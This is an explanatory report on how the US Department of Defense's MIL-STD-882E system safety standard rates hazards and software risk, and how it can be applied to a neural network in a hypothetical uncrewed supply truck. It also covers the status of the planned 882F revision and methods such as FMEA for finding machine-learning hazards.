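# Applying MIL-STD-882 System Safety Practice to Machine-Learning Components

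## How MIL-STD-882 rates hazards and software

MIL-STD-882 is the US Department of Defense's standard practice for system safety, in which engineers look for ways a system could kill, injure or destroy, and reduce the risk before anyone is exposed to it. The department first published the standard in July 1969. It covers hardware and software from design to disposal and binds a contractor when a contract calls for it. Revision E, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), added the software safety practices that matter most for machine learning. The current text is Change 1 to that revision, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), dated 27 September 2023.

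Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E did not alter the rating scheme. In *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, Hales (2023) lists a new definition of civilian harm, a mention of civilian-harm requirements among those a programme must identify, updated references to department instructions, and clearer wording in two introductory paragraphs, but no changes to the tables. DeLuca and Vega (2024), two Pentagon officials, describe the same additions in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*. They also note that department engineering policy requires a programme's lead systems engineer to apply the MIL-STD-882E method. MIL-STD-882E is still in use, and the Department of the Air Force (2026) cited its "High" risk level in a safety supplement of 1 May 2026.

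A contract can require any of the standard's many optional tasks, such as a functional hazard analysis. If it names none, only the definitions in Section 3 and the general requirements in Section 4 are binding. The tables for severity, probability, risk and software are in Section 4, but the numerical ranges for probability are in an appendix that offers guidance only.

### Hazards, mishaps and the eight elements

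In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed truck carries supplies between warehouses on a military base. A neural network processes images from cameras that cover the road ahead and commands the truck to stop when it detects a person in the truck's path. Soldiers, civilian staff and visitors walk the same roads.

The standard defines a mishap as an unintended event that causes death, injury, illness, environmental damage, or damage to equipment or property. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. For the truck, the mishap is the collision, and the hazard is the condition just before it, when the truck is driving towards a person the network has not detected. A causal factor is whatever triggers the hazard, such as low sun washing out the picture. Risk combines the severity of the mishap with its probability.

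The standard arranges the work in eight elements. The order is the typical one, and engineers may go back and repeat steps.

1. **Document the approach.** The programme manager and the contractor write down how they will manage hazards, which requirements apply and how the programme will obtain formal acceptance of risk.
2. **Identify hazards.** Analysts work through hardware, software, interfaces (including those with people), intended use and surroundings, drawing on mishap records and on experience with similar systems.
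3. **Assess risk.** Each hazard gets a severity category and a probability level.
4. **Identify mitigation measures.** The team lists candidate measures and estimates how much each would reduce the risk.
5. **Reduce risk.** The team chooses among the candidates, weighing cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and puts the chosen ones in place.
6. **Verify and validate.** Analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection must show that the measures exist and that they work.
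7. **Accept the remaining risk.** An official of the right rank does this before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard.
8. **Manage risk for the rest of the system's life.** The programme office watches for new hazards and for changes in users, missions, hardware and software.

A hazard tracking system keeps a running record that both the government and the contractor can access. For each hazard, it lists the initial risk, the risk level the manager hopes to reach, the measures for reducing the risk, the evidence that they worked, and every decision to accept the risk.

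### Severity

The analyst rates severity by the harm a mishap could do to people and the environment and by the financial loss it could cause. Any one qualifying result is enough to put a hazard in a category.

| Severity category | Possible result of the mishap (any one suffices) |
|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death; permanent total disability; irreversible significant environmental impact; loss of $10 million or more |
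| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability; injuries or occupational illness that may put at least three people in hospital; reversible significant environmental impact; loss of at least $1 million but less than $10 million |
| 3 Marginal | Injury or occupational illness costing one or more work days; reversible moderate environmental impact; loss of at least $100,000 but less than $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or occupational illness costing no work day; minimal environmental impact; loss of less than $100,000 |

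The truck's main hazard, driving into an undetected person, is Catastrophic because a loaded truck can kill a pedestrian, and a single possible death is enough for that category. Severity depends on what the mishap could result in, so the rating holds even though the collision would barely dent the truck and many such collisions would end in a broken leg. A lower top speed would make death less likely but would probably not change the category, since a slow truck can still crush someone under its wheels.

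### Probability, and what it is counted over

Probability has six levels. The wording for single items and for fleets is slightly shortened from the mandatory text, and the numbers come from the guidance appendix.

| Level | Over the life of one item | Across a fleet or inventory | Example range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 10⁻¹ or more |
| B Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 10⁻² to just under 10⁻¹ |
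| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 10⁻³ to just under 10⁻² |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but reasonable to expect | 10⁻⁶ to just under 10⁻³ |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 10⁻⁶ |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

These levels give probabilities over the whole life of an item or a fleet, so anyone comparing them with test results per hour, per mile or per camera image has to convert them. Suppose each truck runs for 20,000 hours before the base scraps it. To count as Remote, the collision must have a probability below 10⁻³ over those hours, so the average rate must stay below 10⁻³ ÷ 20,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is one collision in 20 million hours. For Improbable, the rate must be a thousand times lower, or one collision in 20 billion hours.

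Fifty such trucks, each just below the upper limit of the Remote range, together have almost a one-in-twenty chance of hitting somebody during their service. If the programme applied the same numerical ranges to the fleet's life instead of one truck's, the hazard would be rated Probable. The appendix also permits missile firings, flight hours, miles driven or years of service as the denominator, so a probability of 10⁻⁶ means little unless the programme states which it used. The standard requires every programme to document its numerical definitions of probability, and the appendix adds that the programme should define the size of the fleet.

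*Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015) gives the mathematics behind the conversion. It models the standard's scheme as a compound Poisson process, in which mishaps occur at random at an average rate λ and each causes a loss of varying size. The chance of at least one mishap during an exposure T is then 1 − e^(−λT). When λT is small, this is almost exactly λT, which is why simple division works for the truck. The paper also argues that the logarithmic steps suit human intuition because people cannot tell finer gradations apart. That is plausible for the money thresholds, which rise tenfold at each step, but harder to accept for the Remote level, which spans a factor of a thousand.

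The verbal descriptions and example numbers are also inconsistent at the top of the scale. A mishap that "will occur several times" in an item's life has an expected count well above one, yet the example range for Probable, if read as a lifetime probability, stops short of one in ten. The mismatch matters less at the Remote and Improbable levels, where a lethal hazard has to end up. Under the standard, representative data on how often a mishap occurs are generally preferable to the verbal descriptions, which a programme uses when it has no such data.

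### The risk matrix

A severity category and a probability level together form a risk assessment code. Code 1A, for example, means Catastrophic severity and Frequent probability. The matrix assigns each code one of four risk levels.

| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
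| 2 Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4 Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

A Catastrophic hazard is never rated Low. The truck's hazard, with a collision probability in the Remote range, is rated Serious, and the lowest rating it can receive without being eliminated is Medium. Level F is for hazards that no longer exist, and the standard expressly prohibits a programme from claiming it on the basis of doctrine, training, warnings or protective equipment.

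Programmes may not use their own risk matrix without formal approval, and any alternative must derive from the standard's tables. Hales reports that a joint working group identified 31 non-government standards as possible replacements for MIL-STD-882E and found one, the industry standard GEIA-STD-0010, worth a full evaluation. The group rejected it in December 2022, partly because it lacked a mandatory risk matrix and language that could bind a contractor.

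### The order of precedence for reducing risk

When engineers choose mitigation measures, they must follow an order of preference, from most to least effective. The standard calls this the system safety design order of precedence.

1. **Eliminate the hazard through design selection.** The base could fence the truck's route so that nobody can walk on it.
2. **Reduce risk through design alteration.** A lighter truck with a lower top speed would stop sooner and hit less hard.
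3. **Add engineered features or devices.** A pressure-sensitive bumper could cut the drive on contact.
4. **Provide warning devices.** The truck could carry a horn and a flashing light.
5. **Use signage, procedures, training and protective equipment.** Crossing signs and bright vests belong here. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, a programme should avoid relying on these alone.

The person-detecting network is an engineered feature, third in this list, because it actively interrupts the sequence of events that leads to a collision. A design team should therefore be able to explain why it did not build the fence instead. The network is also a safety-critical item under the standard, because that term covers any hardware or software that a programme uses to mitigate a hazard with Catastrophic or Critical potential, as well as items that could cause one.

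*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) argues that MIL-STD-882E provides a general method but does little to define specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk, and it draws on ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, to fill the gap. This criticism is fair for hardware and vehicle design. For software, MIL-STD-882E does tie the amount of work to a rating, though in very few words.

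### Why software gets a different rating

Engineers can run a thousand bearings until they wear out and use the records to predict how the next thousand will behave. This doesn't work for software, because its failures come from mistakes in specification, design or code rather than wear. Every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, and each mistake stays hidden until the right combination of inputs triggers it. The Department of Defense therefore says that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" and cannot be based on historical data. It instead rates how much control the software has over the hazard, and requires more analysis and testing the greater that control is and the worse the possible mishap.

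Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, set out the sequence for a conference of defence engineers a few months after the revision appeared:

1. Start from an identified hazard and its system risk.
2. Decide how much control the software has over that hazard. This gives the software control category (SCC).
3. Combine the SCC with the severity of the mishap. This gives the software criticality index (SwCI) and, with it, the level of rigor (LOR), meaning the set of analysis and test tasks the software must undergo.
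4. Check whether the team has completed those tasks. If it has not, the hazard receives a risk level fixed in advance. If it has, the results feed into a fresh assessment of the hazard's risk.

The hazard as a whole still needs a probability level for the risk matrix, but the standard does not require a failure rate for the software on its own.

| SCC | Name | What the software does | What can still prevent the mishap if it fails |
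|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous | Controls potentially safety-significant hardware | Nothing: no control entity has a predetermined, safe way to detect the problem and intervene |
| 2 | Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | For control software, independent safety mechanisms with time to act; for a display, very little, since its failure or delay lets the mishap happen |
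| 3 | Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a control entity must complete, or generates safety-critical information for critical decisions | Redundant, independent, fault-tolerant mechanisms for each hazardous condition |
| 4 | Influential | Generates safety-related information that an operator uses in decisions | The operator does not need to act on it to avoid a mishap |
| 5 | No safety impact | Has no control over safety-significant hardware and neither provides nor carries safety-significant information | Not applicable |

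The standard does not define "control entity", but a human operator or a separate controller would fit. The category depends heavily on what surrounds the software, so the same program could be category 1 in a vehicle with no other safeguard and category 3 in a vehicle with several. Complexity also matters. The notes for category 1 include multiple subsystems, interacting parallel processors and time-critical functions, while those for category 2 include moderate complexity and few interfaces. For the truck's network, the choice depends on what else could stop the truck in time, and competent engineers can disagree about it.

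The software safety criticality matrix then gives the index.

| Severity | SCC 1 | SCC 2 | SCC 3 | SCC 4 | SCC 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | SwCI 1 | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 5 |
| 2 Critical | SwCI 1 | SwCI 2 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 5 |
| 3 Marginal | SwCI 3 | SwCI 3 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 5 |
| 4 Negligible | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 4 | SwCI 5 |

This table looks like the risk matrix, but the standard warns against confusing the two. An index of 1 means that the software needs the most scrutiny, not that the design is unacceptable. In the Catastrophic row, which applies to a machine that can kill, categories 1 and 2 both lead to SwCI 1. A team that adds an independent safeguard, and so moves its software from category 1 to category 2, makes the system safer but still has the same list of tasks, which gets shorter only at category 3.

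### The tasks, and the price of leaving them undone

| Index | Minimum level-of-rigor tasks | Risk level if tasks are unspecified or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety-specific testing | High |
| SwCI 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety-specific testing | Serious |
| SwCI 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety-specific testing | Medium |
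| SwCI 4 | Safety-specific testing | Low |
| SwCI 5 | None, once safety engineers have assessed the software as "Not Safety" | Not Safety |

If a programme leaves tasks undone, the programme manager has to document a decision either to pay for the work or to prepare a formal risk assessment so that somebody can accept the risk at the level in the right-hand column. For SwCI 1 software, the second option means asking an official to accept a High risk. Programmes can tailor the software tables with formal approval, but according to the guidance, a tailored matrix should require at least as much work as the original.

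The standard describes each set of tasks in a single line. Its second appendix suggests specific tasks: code walkthroughs, independent design reviews, tracing each safety function to the module that implements it, tests with out-of-bounds inputs, tests of failure modes, and repeat testing after changes. Engineers find more detail in the joint *Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, to which the standard refers them, and in *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide by the armed services' software safety authorities (JS-SSA).

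Risk can also remain after the tasks are completed, since they may reveal defects. The same appendix gives example criteria for rating a defect by what remains to prevent the mishap. A defect is High if it can lead directly to a Catastrophic or Critical mishap, or if no independent, functioning interlock remains to prevent one. It is Serious if one independent interlock or human action remains, Medium if two remain, and Low if three remain. Suppose that testers find a fault in the truck's ordinary stopping code that sometimes discards a stop command. If only the pressure-sensitive bumper remains to prevent a death, and it works independently of that code, the defect is Serious. Smith told engineers to use this table for software's contribution to risk, although the appendix is not a mandatory part of the standard. Under the appendix, a programme should also assess insufficient evidence as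 risk.

### How a neural network is trained and then used

The network that detects people for the truck is in effect one long calculation. It takes the brightness values of a camera picture, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers with a simple non-linear step between layers, and produces scores for how likely each part of the picture is to contain a person. The multipliers, called weights, typically number in the millions, and engineers set them by training the network rather than by hand. People first collect many pictures and mark every person in them. A training program then runs the pictures through the network and measures how far the scores are from the marks, which is called the loss, L. It calculates how a small change in each weight w would alter L and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L, replacing w with w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small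 step size. After many thousands of rounds, the engineers stop training, freeze the weights and install the network on the truck. In use, called inference, the network runs the same calculation on each new picture, and a few lines of ordinary code compare the scores with a threshold and command the stop.

Nobody in this process writes down what a person looks like. A reviewer can check the code that carries out the multiplications line by line, but this won't show whether the truck will stop for a soldier in a rain poncho, because that behaviour depends on the weights, which depend on the pictures. The standard defines software to include computer data as well as instructions, so on any natural reading it covers the weights. Yet the strictest tasks in the table are analyses of requirements, architecture, design and code.

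Civil certification has met the same difficulty. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes similar standards, in which the level of risk determines how rigorous the development rules must be, and argues against treating machine-learning software as "classical" software under them. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, whose levels run from A, for software whose failure would be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. It concludes, more hopefully, that a learned component can meet the reduced set of objectives for Level D despite major incompatibilities with traditional development. The truck's hazard is Catastrophic, so a result for low-criticality software gives its designers little support.

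## Which rules and guidance apply to a learned component

MIL-STD-882E covers the truck's person-detecting network but contains no guidance on machine learning (Green, 2023, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*). Green was giving his own view at a conference of defence engineers, not that of the Navy centre where he works. Several military offices have since written or planned guidance to fill the gap, and the Air Force had already drafted a replacement standard. A programme's safety lead needs to know which of these documents are binding, which are advice and which are only drafts.

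### What binds a programme

Department instructions bind the government's own staff. A contractor has to follow the law and whatever its contract cites.

The main instruction is the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), which sets engineering rules for programmes that develop or buy military systems. It requires the MIL-STD-882E method, and it also requires the lead systems engineer, who works for the programme manager, to use the guidance in the joint *Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* to reach an acceptable level of software risk. The handbook offers suggestions, but a programme cannot ignore it, so a sensible safety lead would follow it or record why they departed from it.

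The instruction's paragraph on system safety does not mention machine learning, but several of its requirements affect the truck. The programme must describe its safety strategy in its systems engineering plan. A representative of the future users must take part throughout and formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk. The programme's software plan must also cover reused software and commercial products, which would include a network that another company had already trained.

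These rules were still in place in early 2026. A January information sheet from the Department of War (2026), the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025, listed DoDI 5000.88 as the department's systems engineering policy. A related instruction, 5000.02, governs the routes a programme can take through acquisition. It changed on 8 April 2026, according to AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026). The 2012 text of MIL-STD-882E, as quoted in EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*, referred readers to 5000.02 for who may accept risk, so a safety lead should check the current version of both instructions.

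Services and individual commands add their own rules. One example is the Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), a supplement that is mandatory for everyone at that Air Force test centre. It keeps MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 as its reference but relabels the results:

- A hazard that MIL-STD-882E rates Serious becomes Medium at Arnold, and a group or division commander can accept it without consulting anyone outside the centre.
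- For software, the relabelling goes the other way, and Arnold treats a Serious risk as High.
- If human action is one of the main safeguards, analysts may not rate the mishap's probability below level C, because people err between once in ten and once in a thousand times in safety-critical work.

If the truck ran at Arnold, its main hazard would therefore drop from Serious to Medium, as long as its safety did not depend on a supervisor with a stop button. A reviewer who sees only "Medium" in a hazard record has to ask which scale the analyst used.

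### The attempts to write MIL-STD-882F

The headquarters of Air Force Materiel Command drafted a revision F in January 2021. According to Green, its cover letter said that software hazard analysis had for years assumed deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input, and called the existing guidance on machine learning and AI "woefully lacking". The letter was right that the guidance was lacking, but slightly wrong about why. A network with frozen weights, like the one on the truck, is also deterministic, at least in principle. It is hard to analyse because nobody specified how it should respond to each picture.

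The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors. It lacked finished versions of the two parts a programme would need most, a matrix for rating how critical an AI function is and the "Artificial Intelligence Criticality Index" derived from it. The level-of-rigor tasks for AI also needed more work. Without all of these, an engineer could not use the draft to decide how much analysis and testing the truck's network required.

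On 10 February 2021, weeks after the Air Force wrote its draft, the department's senior standardization officials decided to set up a Joint System Safety Standards Working Group. They approved its charter on 17 September, and the group first met on 27 October. According to an October 2024 status briefing by DeLuca and Vega, its members come from all the services, the Missile Defense Agency and the department's explosives safety board, along with the office of the chief digital and AI officer and specialist groups on software and human factors. The charter gave the group three options: revise MIL-STD-882E, cancel it and adopt an industry standard, or replace parts of it with references to industry standards.

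The group spent 2022 looking for an industry standard to replace MIL-STD-882E. It listed ten essential elements, including hazard tracking, formal risk acceptance and language that can bind a contractor, and decided that a replacement had to meet all ten. The only serious candidate failed in December 2022. In March 2023, the Defense Standardization Council, which oversees such decisions, told the group to formally ask standards bodies whether they could meet the department's needs and to list the gaps in MIL-STD-882E.

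Change 1 followed in September 2023 and addressed harm to civilians, not AI. The next month, Green told the conference that MIL-STD-882E was "currently under revision". At the same conference, Hales listed choosing between an industry standard, an update and a mixture of the two as a future step. Hales's account is safer to rely on because it reported the working group's own plan. The future steps in that plan also included an "initial draft" of MIL-STD-882F, which suggests that the group had not adopted the Air Force's 2021 text.

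By October 2024, the group's technical team had found 62 gaps and ranked them by priority. The published slides don't list the gaps, so it is unclear how many concern machine learning. The voting members had scheduled six meetings between August and October to go through them. DeLuca and Vega said that if the group recommended a revision and the council approved it, the Air Force would prepare the new text in increments, first an 882F and then an 882G. The first increment might not contain rules on AI. Keeping, replacing and cancelling the standard were all still possible.

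As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the department has issued MIL-STD-882F. The best evidence is the Arnold supplement of May 2026, because it cites MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 throughout and the Air Force is responsible for preparing the standard. A commercial catalogue's entry for an early version, NPFC's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (1996), lists the text of 27 September 2023 as the newest. The Defense Standardization Program Office's agenda for its August 2026 conference, *Defense Standardization Program Conference* (2026), included no session on system safety. In *Defense Standardization Program Townhall*, the office's director, Heaphy (2026), listed revisions to the office's procedures and formatting standards but did not mention 882. These omissions are weak evidence because the conference was a general one. A safety lead can settle the question by looking up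 the standard in ASSIST, the department's official database of standards.

### Why the revision has been slow

The participants' accounts point to procedure and staffing more than to disputes over machine learning. Hales explained that public law requires federal agencies to use non-government standards where lawful and practical. Under its manual, the department must consider using, revising or helping to develop such a standard before writing its own. The council was worried about meeting these requirements when it sent the working group back to the standards bodies in 2023.

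The group's technical team began the gap analysis on 31 May 2023 and expected to have the findings ranked in two to three months, but the voting members were still reviewing the results in autumn 2024. In June 2023, the group's co-chairs received a final draft of the letter asking standards bodies for nine pieces of information, but they had still not sent it sixteen months later.

The department can move faster when it has a deadline. The Secretary of Defense's action plan on civilian harm required a change to MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023. The Air Force finished its draft wording in June, received comments in July, and published Change 1 three days before the deadline. That was a far smaller job than writing rules for neural networks, but the public record shows no comparable deadline for AI. A large revision can also take years even when everyone agrees to it. The government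 and industry spent three years updating the military's airworthiness handbook (lesliehenry1, 2026, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*).

Few people are available for the work. The Pentagon system safety team shown in DeLuca's *Specialty Engineering Overview* (2024) had only a handful of people, who also worked on civilian harm, training courses and several other guides. Across the department, according to Heaphy, 471 people manage 28,041 active standards, or about 60 each.

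In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, Mutuel, who works in the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, describes a further problem for the Army, the degradation of its "corporate" knowledge. In a 2024 briefing, Mutuel argued that technology and the ways soldiers use it change too quickly for the Army's deliberate pace of updating regulations, and that local initiatives have to provide a framework in the meantime. This fairly describes what has happened, but under local rules the same word means different levels of risk in different places, as seen at Arnold.

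### The guidance and who writes it

Under DoDI 5000.88, engineers are to use the joint handbook, which dates from 2010, two years before MIL-STD-882E. Green's 2023 list of relevant standards still gave that edition. The JS-SSA guide of March 2018 links the software requirements of MIL-STD-882E to the matching parts of the handbook. The handbook and the guide are the natural starting point for the truck's ordinary code, such as the code that converts the network's scores into a stop command.

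The Pentagon's system safety team planned a separate handbook on machine learning to cover the network itself. DeLuca scheduled it for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, a period that ended in September 2025. Public documents do not make clear whether the team finished it.

DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Workforce Development*, describe ENG 1410, an online course on AI and system safety from the Defense Acquisition University (now the Warfighting Acquisition University), which trains the department's acquisition staff. The course is for early- and mid-career engineers who already know the basics of hazard analysis. Its four modules cover AI terms and development methods, the choice of algorithms and data, performance measurement, and the hazards that AI can contribute to. Students also learn what counts as evidence that a team has completed the level-of-rigor tasks for AI.

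ENG 1410 draws on MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 and on "Machine Learning and Level of Rigor System Safety Guidance". One lesson covers a criticality index for AI and machine-learning safety functions. The binding standard does not contain this index, so a graduate who applies it to the truck is tailoring the standard, which requires formal approval. A second, more advanced course was in development in October 2024. Its five modules include writing the AI parts of a programme's safety data package.

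DeLuca and Vega do not say who wrote the rigor guidance, but the Navy had already sponsored similar work. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which reviews the safety of Navy weapons, paid for fourteen level-of-rigor tasks for AI. Bruce Nagy, an engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, produced them in March 2022. In 2024 the safety activity was also helping to develop a general course on software system safety. A course on the basics of system safety had no funding at the time, although military and industry engineers at a 2023 meeting had picked the lack of such training as one of their four worst problems.

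The guidance most relevant to the truck is the *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*, dated August 2021. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2022), experts on hardware, software, testing and safety from across the department wrote it for programme managers. It contains three types of precept, or short safety principle. Programmatic precepts concern how an office runs its programme, design precepts concern the machine, and operational precepts concern how people use it. The guide also reviews the state of AI and autonomy, but that review is now badly out of date. By July 2024, DeLuca's plans listed the precepts as a future manual. The department's manuals normally set procedures that its staff have to follow, while a guide only advises.

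The Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun to update Regulation 385-17, its policy on software safety. DSIAC's *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, the announcement of Mutuel's briefing, explains that the command's safety office certifies equipment as safe for its intended use, and that its techniques and criteria need adapting. The update is meant to cover AI at every affected step of the command's software process, including rating how severe an effect is and how much control the software has, setting the level of rigor, and judging defects and design changes. Mutuel listed missing guidance and requirements among the current problems, and expected MIL-STD-882F to deal with AI. The command may therefore have to revise its regulation again, because the standard above it was also due to change.

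Aircraft programmes have further documents to consider, such as the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness' *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022).

### What a programme can do in the meantime

Suppose the Army buys the truck and hires a company to develop it. The documents would then have the following standing.

| Document | Standing for the truck programme |
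|---|---|
| DoDI 5000.88 | Binding on the programme office |
| MIL-STD-882E with Change 1 | Binding on the programme office through DoDI 5000.88, and on the company once the contract cites it |
| Joint software safety handbook (2010) | Guidance that the lead systems engineer must use |
| JS-SSA guide (2018) | Advice |
| Precepts guide for unmanned systems (2021) | Advice |
| ENG 1410 and the Navy's rigor tasks | Training and advice; formal approval needed before they replace anything in the standard's tables |
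| Army Regulation 385-17 of the Aviation and Missile Command | Written for another part of the Army; useful as a model |
| Air Force draft of MIL-STD-882F (2021) | Draft with no force |

The programme manager can make guidance binding by writing it into the contract. If the office wants the company to keep records of every picture used in training, or to carry out some of the Navy's tasks, it should say so in the statement of work before signing. A company that has agreed only to MIL-STD-882E can reasonably ask for more money if the office adds such tasks later. The contract should also name the exact revision of the standard. If it cites revision E, that revision applies until both sides amend the contract, so the company's duties would not change if 882F were published during development.

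Some engineers borrow from civilian standards. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* justifies this by citing the department's policy of building systems from modular parts with open interfaces, which encourages the use of widely accepted standards. ISO 26262 would help with the truck's brakes and wiring but much less with the network, because the 2018 edition has no specific method for software that learns from data.

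A programme that tailors the standard's tables or adds tasks for a learned component should show its plan early to the people who will judge the result. The services' software safety authorities run a joint technical review panel. *Developing a Software System for the Department of War* (Mutuel, 2026) offered developers a half-day session in August 2026 on what to expect from the panel, with presenters from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The truck is not a weapon, so its safety lead should first ask which panel or board has authority over it.

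The standard has no agreed task list for neural networks, so much depends on the reviewers' judgement, and contacting them early matters more than it does for ordinary code. The safety lead could show them the proposed control category, the list of tasks and a description of the evidence the team expects to produce. If the reviewers want to see how the network performs at dusk in winter, the team can easily add those pictures while it is still planning its data collection. If they ask a month before delivery, the team may have to wait for the next winter, retrain the network and repeat its tests.

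## Finding the hazards a neural network can cause

An analyst can look for hazards in ordinary software by asking what happens if the code departs from its specification. A neural network has no such specification, which complicates analysis under MIL-STD-882E, as Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The truck's team most fears that the truck will drive towards a person the network has not detected. It still has to work out how that could happen and what other hazards the network could cause.

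Three methods can help find these hazards. Failure modes and effects analysis works up from the failure of each part, fault tree analysis works down from the accident, and system-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe commands. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for autonomous systems, engineers should supplement the established methods, not replace them.

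### Causes to look for

Whichever method analysts use, they need some idea of what makes a network go wrong. *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022) lists root causes of these problems in AI that advises crews in combat. The table gives the main ones, with an example of each for the truck.

| When it arises | Root cause | Example for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Training data that omit some scenarios or rare cases | No pictures of people in rain ponchos |
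| Before deployment | Wrong labels | Pictures in which nobody marked the people in the background |
| Before deployment | Underfitting, when a network cannot fit even its training data | A network too small to tell people from posts |
| Before deployment | A badly chosen measure of error | Training that treats a missed person as no worse than a false alarm |
| In use | Errors or corruption in incoming data | Mud on the lens |
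| In use | A situation too complex for the AI | A crowd crossing the road when shifts change |
| In use | Operator error or misplaced trust | A supervisor who stops watching because the truck has always stopped |
| In use | Deliberate attack | Someone feeding false pictures to the network |

Johnson also lists overfitting, in which a network does very well on its training data but much worse on new examples. Overfitting begins in training, but the team may not notice it until the truck is in use.

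*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), an earlier Navy study, grouped the causes under the nature of AI systems, the role of data, and how people and machines work together. It warned that root causes may be hard to detect, predict and prevent. The study relied on literature, expert discussion and imagined combat scenarios, so its findings are useful as a checklist but do not show how often each cause leads to harm.

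### Listing wrong outputs

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a design can fail and trace the effect of each failure on the whole system. The smallest parts of a neural network are its weights and its neurons, the units that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. A safety engineer learns little from listing their failures. When the network misses a person in a picture, each neuron has still done the arithmetic that training set up. The effect of one neuron also depends on the picture and on thousands of other neurons, so an analyst would not know what effect to list for "neuron 48,213 gives too low a value". One exception is a memory fault that alters a stored weight, which is an ordinary hardware failure that ordinary memory checks can catch.

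Analysts therefore treat the whole network as one part and list the ways its output can be wrong:

- It misses an object.
- It reports an object that is not there.
- It gives an object the wrong class, such as calling a person a traffic cone.
- It puts an object in the wrong position.
- Its output arrives too late.
- Its confidence is misplaced, with a high score for a wrong answer or a low score for a right one.

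*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach to AI for air and missile defence. It lists nine concerns for the sensing function alone, including failing to detect a threat, losing track of one and mistaking a friendly object for a threat. McDermid and colleagues also include misclassifications and missed detections in the bottom-up stage of their safety process, alongside conventional FMEA.

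Three rows for the truck might look like this.

| Wrong output | Possible cause | Effect | Severity | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed person | A rain poncho hides the person's outline | No stop command, and the truck hits the person | Catastrophic | A second sensor of a different type |
| False object | A long shadow looks like a person | The truck brakes hard, and a vehicle behind runs into it | Catastrophic, since the driver behind could die | A minimum following distance |
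| Late output | The processor overheats and slows down | At 5 metres per second, a half-second delay adds 2.5 metres to the stopping distance | Catastrophic | A timer that stops the truck if no output arrives in time |

Reducing one of the hazards in the first two rows increases the other. If the team lowers the score at which the truck stops, the truck will miss fewer people but brake for more shadows. Staff who get tired of false stops may then start overriding them.

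Analysts can also apply FMEA to the process of developing a network. *The ML FMEA* by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, divides development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the model, and lists possible failures and remedies for each. For example, a slow data request can leave a team training its network on data from the wrong season, so the request should specify the season, place and time of day. When the team imports the data, recordings from different sensors may be out of sync, which time stamps can correct.

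This makes the work easier for safety engineers to review, because many already know the format from factories. The paper offers a method and a pre-filled template, but no evidence that teams who use them build safer networks.

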